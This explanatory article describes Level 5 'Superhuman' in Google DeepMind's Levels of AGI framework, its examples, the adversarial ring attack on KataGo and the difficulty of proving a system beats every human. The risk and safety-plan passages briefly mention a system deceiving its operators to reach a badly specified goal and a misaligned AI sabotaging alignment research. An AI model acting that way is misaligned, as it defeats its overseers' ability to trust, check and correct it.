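# Level 5 "Superhuman" in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework

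## What is Level 5, and how does it relate to the levels below it?

Level 5, "Superhuman", is the highest performance level in the Levels of AGI framework, a scale for grading artificial intelligence (AI) systems against people. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. A Level 5 system outperforms 100% of humans. If it does so on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, it is called Superhuman Narrow AI, and if it does so across a wide range of tasks, it is called artificial superintelligence (ASI). The framework listed three narrow systems at Level 5: the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. It listed no general system at that level.

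Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the framework as a preprint in November 2023. They included Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, and Shane Legg, who had helped to popularize the term AGI among computer scientists in the early 2000s. In July 2024, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) presented the work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

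The authors started from the problem of rival definitions and examined nine, each for AGI or a similar concept. The Turing test, proposed in 1950, checks whether a person can tell a machine's text from another person's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGIs. Two people could therefore agree about what every existing machine could do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris calls AGI "often a very controversial concept". The authors modeled their framework on the standard levels of driving automation, which they believed had made it possible to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars clearly.

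### The table and its thresholds

The framework classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and it determines the rows, Levels 0 to 5. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance level, and it determines the columns, narrow and general. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Physical skill adds to a system's generality, but a system can qualify as general without a body. The authors chose the examples below and call their placements approximate.

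| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for a computer system |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from about 1970 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | not yet achieved |
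| 3, Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, an image generator | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, a chess computer | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold | not yet achieved (ASI) |

Skilled adults are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, they are adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the 50th percentile is a higher bar than it would be among all adults. "Levels of AGI" does not always apply this definition. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model produces better pictures than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general and not with people who draw well.

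The framework's two columns, narrow and general, also record breadth only coarsely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticized the framework for treating generality as binary and proposed five levels of it instead. At Level 5, a system that surpassed everyone in every branch of mathematics would presumably share the narrow cell with a chess engine, and the only other cell is ASI.

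Level 5 differs in kind from the three levels below it. If *s* is a system's score on a task and *Q*(*p*) is the score at percentile *p* among skilled adults, then Level 2 requires *s* ≥ *Q*(50), Level 3 requires *s* ≥ *Q*(90) and Level 4 requires *s* ≥ *Q*(99). Level 5 requires *s* > max(*h*), where *h* runs over the scores of all humans. One more prodigy hardly moves a percentile, but the maximum depends on a single person's score. If a million people have some skill, about 10,000 of them score above the Level 4 threshold, and a system must outscore them all to reach Level 5. Tying with the best of them is not enough, because the definition of Level 5 says "outperforms" where those of the lower levels say "at least".

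The comparison group also changes, from "skilled adults" to "humans". This may make little difference in practice, because the best performer at most tasks is a skilled adult anyway. "Levels of AGI" defines Superhuman performance as "outperforming 100% of humans" and describes ASI as working "at a level that no human can match". Both phrases favor the stricter reading, that a system must outperform every human, which no sample of people is large enough to establish by itself. But the paper also says that percentiles at every level above Emerging refer to a sample of adults with the relevant skill, which leaves some room to argue that a system reaches Level 5 by outperforming everyone in the sample.

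Four of the six principles in "Levels of AGI" support a graded scale with a superhuman top level. One is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Consciousness and humanlike reasoning therefore don't affect a rating, and a chess engine can be superhuman at chess without understanding anything. Another is that performance and generality both count. "Levels of AGI" uses this principle to answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, arguing that a chatbot's generality is not yet good enough if its code and arithmetic are not reliably correct. AlphaFold, despite its accuracy, does not count as AGI under the same principle because it lacks generality.

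"Levels of AGI" also rates systems on what they can be shown to do, whether or not they are deployed. If AGI meant the actual replacement of workers, then laws, social resistance or safety concerns could hold back the rating of a system that already had the ability. Finally, the paper describes a path instead of a single endpoint, so rival definitions of AGI can sit at different levels. It puts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI at Emerging, Legg's at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional, all below Level 5. Since the paper describes AI as moving toward and then past human generality, a scale that stopped at Level 4 would have had no level for where the authors thought the field was heading.

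### How a general system gets its level

A system's general rating is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert, Exceptional or even Superhuman on some of them. As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on factual accuracy, so they rated these models at Level 1 overall. By the same rule, a general system could be better than every human at a few tasks and still be rated Level 1.

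"Levels of AGI" leaves open how many tasks make up "most". Its authors expect a very high percentage, though probably not all, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. The 100% in the definition of Level 5 therefore refers to people, not tasks. An ASI would have to outperform every human at nearly every task, but some human might still outperform it at something. The paper proposes no benchmark that would specify which tasks count.

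Morris and a partly different group of coauthors returned to this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines jaggedness as the extent to which a model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. It describes a general level as a floor of capability with spikes rising above it, though performance can fall below the floor in some areas. As an example, it compares two Google models with people on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 in the competition, where the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which put it (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the mean. On the puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human mean. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model was in roughly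 the top 3% on the competition and the bottom 16% on the puzzles.

By the framework's thresholds, that would be an Expert result in mathematics and a below-Competent result in visual reasoning. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and 0.47 above it in visual reasoning, which would make it almost Exceptional at the first and Competent at the second. Two tests are far too few to determine a system's general level, and the authors offer them only to illustrate the method. They do show why an impressive score on one task is weak evidence of a general system's level.

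### Autonomy and risk

The same paper has a separate scale for how people use a system, with six Levels of Autonomy that run from no AI at Level 0 to a fully autonomous agent at Level 5. The numbering can be confusing because "Level 5" can mean Superhuman performance or full autonomy, and "Expert" is Level 3 on the performance scale but Level 4 on the autonomy scale. Morris and colleagues say that gains in capability "unlock" higher levels of autonomy. For example, they expect people to use AI as a consultant once there is either an Expert Narrow AI for the job or an Emerging AGI. The general system can be at a lower performance level because an Emerging AGI, which is Level 1 overall, probably performs above Level 1 on some tasks.

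A system rated Level 5 for capability does not have to be deployed as a Level 5 agent, because developers can choose less autonomy than a system's capability unlocks. "Levels of AGI" compares this to a future in which fully self-driving cars are common. People may still want cars without automation for driving lessons, driving tests or pleasure, and may need to take over when bad weather blinds the sensors. Similarly, a developer could build an AGI and not let it act on its own, or allow it autonomy only in some settings. The two ratings also carry different assumptions about safety. The paper's notion of a fully autonomous agent includes acting in line with human intentions without constant supervision and knowing when to consult people, neither of which is required for superhuman performance.

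The paper links different risks to different levels. It predicts that Expert AGI will bring economic disruption and job losses, but also reduce some of the errors that weaker systems make. It links existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, mainly to Level 4 AGI and to ASI. Its example is a system that can outperform its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal. The paper also warns that the first nation to achieve ASI might gain a substantial military and geopolitical advantage, and that international relations could become unstable if AI moved up the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy could adapt.

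The most extreme dangers do not begin at the line between Level 4 and Level 5, and the risks at Level 5 differ between narrow and general systems. For narrow systems at every level, including AlphaFold, the authors expect the risks to come more from how people use them. For general systems, the risks also depend on the order in which abilities develop. The authors give the example of a system that gains strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning, which they consider a dangerous combination. Morris and colleagues developed this idea in the 2026 paper on jaggedness. They consider major effects unlikely while a model's floor is still at Emerging, whatever its spikes, but leave open whether a Competent floor with the right spikes could bring risks that the framework had assigned to higher levels.

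### Revisions, and the levels that DeepMind's safety plan covers

The preprint and the conference paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso". In a revision dated September 2025, the authors renamed it "Exceptional", which they thought described the level better. They did not change the definition of Level 5. Their assessment of language models is still dated September 2023, so it does not cover the systems of 2025 or late 2026.

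Later work at Google DeepMind has built on the framework without adopting all of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes it as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for the Competent level but reserves "ASI" for systems above Level 5 that outperform large groups of experts.

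The new name for Level 4, "Exceptional AGI", came from Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use Exceptional AGI as their reference point, which they describe as a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They focus on safety measures that fit current training methods and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

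The plan by Shah and colleagues still covers some superhuman AI systems, including those with concepts or abilities that unaided people cannot easily follow. For these it relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge another system's output. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Shah and colleagues think such methods could work on a system moderately more capable than its overseer, though perhaps not on a superintelligence, which they define, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. A system slightly better than the best human at most tasks would be an ASI under the Levels of AGI, yet it could be close enough to its overseers in capability for the plan to apply. The plan's limit therefore differs from the boundary between Levels 4 and 5.

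One of the plan's assumptions is that there is "no human ceiling", so progress will not stop when AI equals the most capable person at a task. The authors point to the narrow tasks at which machines already surpass people, and to a trend toward more general systems. Their examples of superhuman systems include Deep Blue, which the Levels of AGI table puts at Level 4. They also searched for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

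Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability will not jump sharply without a large jump in inputs such as computing power and research effort. This justifies postponing work on superintelligence, because researchers would see intermediate systems first and could learn from them. But progress could still be fast in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI will accelerate AI research, in which case the interval between Level 4 and a general Level 5 might be short. They propose handing a growing share of safety research to AI as well, with each generation of aligned systems helping to align the next. That depends on the earlier systems actually being aligned, since a misaligned one could sabotage research that people would find hard to check.

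## Do AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish outperform every human?

In ordinary use, all three programs are better at their tasks than any person. But the evidence for the two game-playing programs is mostly indirect, and in Go the claim "outperforms 100% of humans" is hard to defend in its strictest sense. Morris and colleagues argue only for AlphaFold's placement, saying it performs above the level of the world's top scientists. They give citations for AlphaZero and Stockfish but no results. They based the approximate placements in their table on published descriptions or on experience with deployed systems.

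### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment, for instance by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences in other organisms.

The main evidence for its rating comes from CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that biologists run every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and they give entrants only the sequences. The test is therefore blind. To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the measured shape and calculate

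GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*ₙ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *n* ångströms of their measured position. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter.) AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best entrant.

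The other entrants were about 100 research groups using their own prediction software. Beating them is a stronger result than beating unaided people, since a team of specialists with computers should predict better than any of its members alone. But DeepMind's entry was not fully automated, because its team intervened manually on a few of the proteins.

CASP treats laboratory measurements of a protein's shape as the truth, so by its standard the laboratories had better answers than AlphaFold. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may use tools when a benchmark compares them with AI, and suggest that this may depend on the task. If a laboratory counts as a tool, crystallographers outperform AlphaFold at finding a protein's shape, but nobody matched AlphaFold in 2020 using only the sequence and a computer. AlphaFold therefore has a good claim to Level 5 at predicting shape from sequence,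 which is how Morris and colleagues define the task.

AlphaFold's predictions still fit experimental data significantly less well than models determined by experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data that did not depend on any earlier model (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, 2023). The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the data, compared with 0.86 for the models that laboratories had published. Some parts AlphaFold predicted with high confidence were wrong. One reason is that a protein's shape can depend on its surroundings and on the molecules bound to it, which the sequence does not specify.

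In 2024, the CASP16 assessors found that entrants had not missed the overall fold of any protein domain (a section that folds as a unit). Most leading groups built on AlphaFold or its successor, so nobody could repeat the 2020 comparison between AlphaFold and everyone else. In predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, a related task, the best group succeeded more than 60% of the time with a method that did not rely mainly on AlphaFold. These results don't invalidate the original rating, but they show how narrow it is.

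### AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-play* (2018), Silver and colleagues tested it against the strongest programs they had for each game. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57.5% if a draw counts as half a point. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against a program called Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program.

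AlphaZero's opponents were other programs, so its rank above people has to be inferred from a chain of matches. In Go, a version of AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero then beat that version 100–0, and AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero. The 100–0 result makes the conclusion very plausible because it leaves a wide margin between the human champion and AlphaZero. But the inference assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C.

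Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that searches very large numbers of possible continuations. It is far stronger than the engines that were already beating world champions around the turn of the century, which is the main support for its "Superhuman" rating. Its match with AlphaZero doesn't support the rating, because Stockfish lost. The 2023 version that Morris and colleagues cite is much stronger than the one AlphaZero played, because its developers added a neural network for judging positions in 2020. Few chess players would dispute that Stockfish is better than any human player, but this is again an inference from games between machines.

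### Why are Deep Blue and AlphaGo only at Level 4?

Deep Blue and AlphaGo did play the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. If the two were equally strong, Deep Blue would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. The rematch therefore showed that Deep Blue could beat the champion, but it was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, so Level 4 seems a fair rating.

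AlphaGo is harder to place because the name covers several programs. Morris and colleagues cite two papers for it, from 2016 and 2017. The first describes the program that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, this was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Some commentators stressed that Fan, a 2-dan professional, was much weaker than Lee Sedol, a 9-dan. Level 4 would be a reasonable rating on this evidence alone.

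The 2017 paper, however, is about AlphaGo Zero, which won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It also won 39% of its games against AlphaZero, so if AlphaZero is superhuman at Go, AlphaGo Zero almost certainly is too. By the framework's definition, it belongs at Level 5. Level 4 is defensible for Deep Blue and the first AlphaGo, but not for AlphaGo Zero, which the table also calls AlphaGo.

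### The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

The assumption of transitivity failed in a series of experiments on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an "adversary", solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond to a position, but could not read the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

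The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate falls only one move before the capture. KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary that beats it is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring-shaped positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but researchers trained new ones that also beat KataGo. The table shows the results against successive versions of KataGo. A "visit" is one step of the search that KataGo runs before each move, so more visits mean stronger play.

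| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
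| May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

The later results come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who put KataGo's superhuman threshold at only 64 visits. They also tried two defenses of their own. First, they trained KataGo against nine successive adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. Second, they replaced the type of neural network, but the ring attack still worked. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to handle a different kind of opponent.

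Level 5 compares systems with humans, so a win by another machine does not by itself count against it. But people can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor of both papers, learned it from the adversary's games and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Wang and colleagues add that he won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

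Other players have since used the attack against several leading Go programs. None of these tests involved AlphaZero, but Timbers and colleagues (2022) attacked a replica of it. Their adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica at 800 visits was at least as good as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. AlphaZero probably had a similar weakness, although nobody has shown that a person could have exploited it. These experiments do not show whether Stockfish has such a weakness, because Wang and colleagues leave open whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable.

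### Better on average, or better against everyone?

Without the trick, even the best player in the world needs a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

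Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4½ points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes how he avoided fights and secured territory in the deciding game, winning by 11½ points. Commentators had thought even one win would be a good result. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overlooks Pelrine's victories. Korean journalist 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and mentions the handicap.

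Lee Sedol recalls in Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* that after retiring he lost to a Go AI even though he had two extra stones. He says he barely won a later match in which the AI had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time.

The strongest professional needed two extra stones to beat KataGo, while an amateur who knew its weakness could give it nine and still win. Whether KataGo "outperforms 100% of humans" depends on whether the phrase refers to its average results or its results against each person. Its win rate in even games is close to 100% when averaged over all players, or over all professionals. But to outperform every human head to head, it would need to win more than half of its even games against each person, and it won less than 10% against Pelrine. Requiring it never to lose to anyone would be unreasonable, since even a much stronger player sometimes loses.

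A defender of the Level 5 rating could reply that performance means how well a system usually plays, just as a tennis champion is still the champion despite a losing record against one awkward opponent. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practiced with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before they did. Morris and colleagues similarly think a general system's few remaining failures could be so atypical as to be "practically irrelevant".

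"Levels of AGI" is stricter with DALL-E 2, keeping it out of Level 4 because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. The two judgments are consistent if flaws are weighed by how often they appear in normal use. DALL-E 2's users ran into bad hands without looking for them, whereas KataGo's opponents almost never built the ring by accident.

This is a good reason to keep rating KataGo and AlphaZero as superhuman in ordinary play. It is a weaker reason when an opponent can choose the situation, because the opponent can deliberately trigger a flaw in nearly every game, even if it rarely appears by chance. Some humans can then match the program. AlphaFold is less exposed to this problem because natural proteins do not evolve to exploit its flaws.

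### Calculators and self-driving cars

A pocket calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, so by performance alone it would be at Level 5. But Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", which is hard to reconcile with their principle that ratings should depend on what a system can do and not on how it works.

This must be because a system has to count as AI before it gets a performance rating. But the framework has no test for this, and the table's examples don't suggest an obvious one. SHRDLU and a compiler, which translates programming languages, both use hand-written rules, yet the table puts SHRDLU at Level 1 and the compiler at Level 0. Level 0 is therefore a separate category for things that are not AI, some of which outperform all humans, rather than the bottom of the performance scale.

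Morris and colleagues think a fully autonomous car would probably be Superhuman Narrow AI, though they say in a footnote that it might arguably be at Level 4. They suspect that such cars may have to be superhuman before the public accepts them as safe. That is a reason to want a Level 5 car, but it doesn't show that a car able to drive itself everywhere has reached Level 5.

A car that crashed less often than the average driver would be a great improvement but could still be well short of Level 5, which requires it to be better than the best driver. Crash records alone could not show that a car had reached Level 5, because many careful drivers go decades without a crash and the car could at best tie with them. A tester would need a finer measure, such as how the car and the best drivers handle the same staged emergencies.

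## Could anyone show that a system outperforms 100% of humans, and has a general system done it?

Testing a sample of people cannot show that a system outperforms every human, because the sample will almost certainly leave out the best performer. The claim can still be well supported if the system's lead is enormous. It is harder to support for a general system, because someone must first decide which tasks count. No general system had reached Level 5 by December 2026, although by then AI systems had earned perfect scores in the leading mathematics contest for school students.

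### What can a sample of people show?

Suppose a system outscores all 1,000 people in a random sample of those who have some skill. If a fraction *p* of the whole skilled population could match or beat it, the chance that a sample of *n* people includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 1,000 people, a tester could be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.3% of the population would match or beat the system. In a skilled population of 10 million, that is up to 30,000 people.

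A larger sample lowers the limit but doesn't bring it to zero. If exactly one person among the 10 million can match the system, a tester would need to examine 9.5 million people to have a 95% chance of including that person. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary must be rare, but nobody can conclude that there were none.

Level 4 is much easier to test. If 1% or more of skilled adults could match a system, it would have less than a 5% chance of outscoring everyone in a random sample of 300. A sample of 1,000 gives about 95% confidence that the Level 4 threshold, the 99th percentile, lies between the fourth and seventeenth highest scores. Testing more people narrows that range.

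The highest score in a sample, by contrast, tends to rise as the sample grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 million about 5.3. A tester could try to estimate the larger group's top score from the smaller group, but would have to assume that the normal distribution still holds for scores far above any in the sample.

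### How DeepMind's researchers would measure the human range

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues propose a way to compare AI systems with people across ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the system several kinds of task for each faculty and keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. An independent party would audit the tasks and the results. A large group of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperformed.

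The human group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Levels of AGI uses "skilled adults". A sample of a few thousand would include some good mathematicians but probably none of the world's best, so a system could beat everyone in it and still be well short of Level 5 in mathematics.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but that this result would need further scrutiny because a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. In a footnote, they consider a stronger test, in which the system must equal or exceed the highest human score on every faculty, but object that it is "difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum value". Even passing this test would not show that a system had reached Level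 5, because the test counts a tie as a pass and covers only the people in the sample.

Testers can do better than a random sample by looking for the best people. This works in chess and Go, where decades of tournaments have ranked the players, but there are no world rankings for skills like explaining a diagnosis to a patient or finding the flaw in a business plan. Even where rankings exist, the top-ranked person may not be the hardest for a system to beat, as an amateur showed by defeating KataGo.

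It is sometimes possible to show that a system outperforms everyone without testing a sample of people. A calculator, for example, multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any person, by a margin far larger than the differences between people. The case for Stockfish is similar. Morris and colleagues also argue that a system able to do tasks people cannot do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, would outperform all humans by definition. Level 5 is hardest to establish when a system is only slightly better than the best people.

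### Who chooses the tasks, and may people use tools?

A general system must also reach its level on most cognitive tasks, and the Levels of AGI framework has no benchmark that lists them. Morris and colleagues say that building one is immensely complex and needs contributors from many organizations and disciplines. They leave open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. Their main candidates for compulsory tasks are the metacognitive ones of learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and modeling what other people think.

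These choices could decide whether a system counts as an ASI. A task list heavy on arithmetic, recall and things people cannot do would favor machines, while one with more teaching and negotiation might not. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) objects that defining AGI as better-than-human performance lets whoever makes the claim pick the tasks. The verdict then applies only to the kinds of tasks on that list.

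Aguilera Briones aims that objection at looser definitions than the Levels of AGI, which he rates highly for explicitly requiring generality. But he gives the framework only a partial mark for testability, because it describes what a benchmark should be like without supplying one. He also notes that the choice of benchmark remains tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems to be rated, though he does not accuse it of bias. Until there is an agreed benchmark, anyone who calls a general system Level 5 has to choose the tasks, so in practice his objection applies to this framework too.

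Morris and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Because nobody can list every task a general intelligence might do, they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They would treat a system as having reached a level, for practical purposes, if it passes most of the benchmark at that level, including the new tasks. This guards well against developers who prepare a system for a known list of tasks.

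It works less well at Level 5, because a newly invented task has no experts. The best human score in the first week might be far below what people could achieve after a few years of practice, so a system could beat everyone only because they had not had time to practice.

The result also depends on which tools people may use, and Morris and colleagues include AI-powered tools among the possibilities. If people could consult the system under test, no system could reach Level 5, because people could copy its answers and tie. Burnell and colleagues would give people at least the tools that they expect the AI system to use. They also warn that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. The 2026 paper on jaggedness instead compares a model with unaided people, which Morris and colleagues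 call a simplification.

### Generality by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting an AI agent's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose the following grades and apply them to four systems.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain | none |
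| G.1 | one specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks | none |

The objection applies more strongly to the framework's table than to its definition. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but their table has only two columns for it. With the finer grades, Stockfish would be at G.1 and AlphaZero, which plays three board games, at G.2. A system that surpassed everyone in all of mathematics might also be at G.2, so it would no longer share a category with Stockfish.

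The grades do not replace the performance levels, because "mastery" of a domain is not defined by a percentile. Used together, the two scales could describe a system as superhuman at G.2 but only competent at G.3. An ASI would need to be superhuman at G.4 or a little beyond, though it may still fail at a few tasks.

### What do spikes and floors reveal?

The jaggedness paper offers a way to put different tasks on one scale. For each task *i*, Morris and colleagues calculate

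*z*′ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)),

where *x*ᵢ is the model's score, *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of human scores, and *C* is a limit, for example 3. The formula gives the number of standard deviations between the model and the average person, but clips anything beyond the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 1.99 in mathematics is within the limit, so clipping leaves it unchanged. A model 9 standard deviations above the human mean would get a 3.

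The authors clip the scores because a few very large ones could otherwise dominate the rest, and the calculation can fail on tasks that people cannot do. They concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile instead. Clipping is reasonable for measuring unevenness, but it hides the information needed for a Level 5 rating. If human scores are normally distributed, about 13,500 people in a population of 10 million are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. A model with a score of 3 could rank anywhere from below all of them to above all of them.

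A model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its clipped scores. On the two tests in the paper, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model was much better at visual puzzles. But the mathematics competition has only 15 questions, and a perfect score would be (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean. Gemini 3 Pro was at 2.29, so even a much larger gain in mathematical ability could have raised its score by only another 0.21. Some of the fall in the index may therefore come from the test's ceiling rather than from more even ability.

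Morris and colleagues base a system's general rating on its weaker tasks, so getting even better at its strongest ones does not raise its level. To reach general Level 5, it must improve at the weaker tasks until it beats the best human at nearly all of them.

### General systems in late 2026

Mathematics is one of the areas where AI systems perform best. In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to an AFP report in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

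Human contestants have also achieved perfect scores at past Olympiads, so the systems only equaled what some teenagers had done, and a tie is not enough for Level 5. No system could have done better, since the maximum score is 42. Even a win would have shown only that the systems were better than the strongest school students, not the strongest mathematicians.

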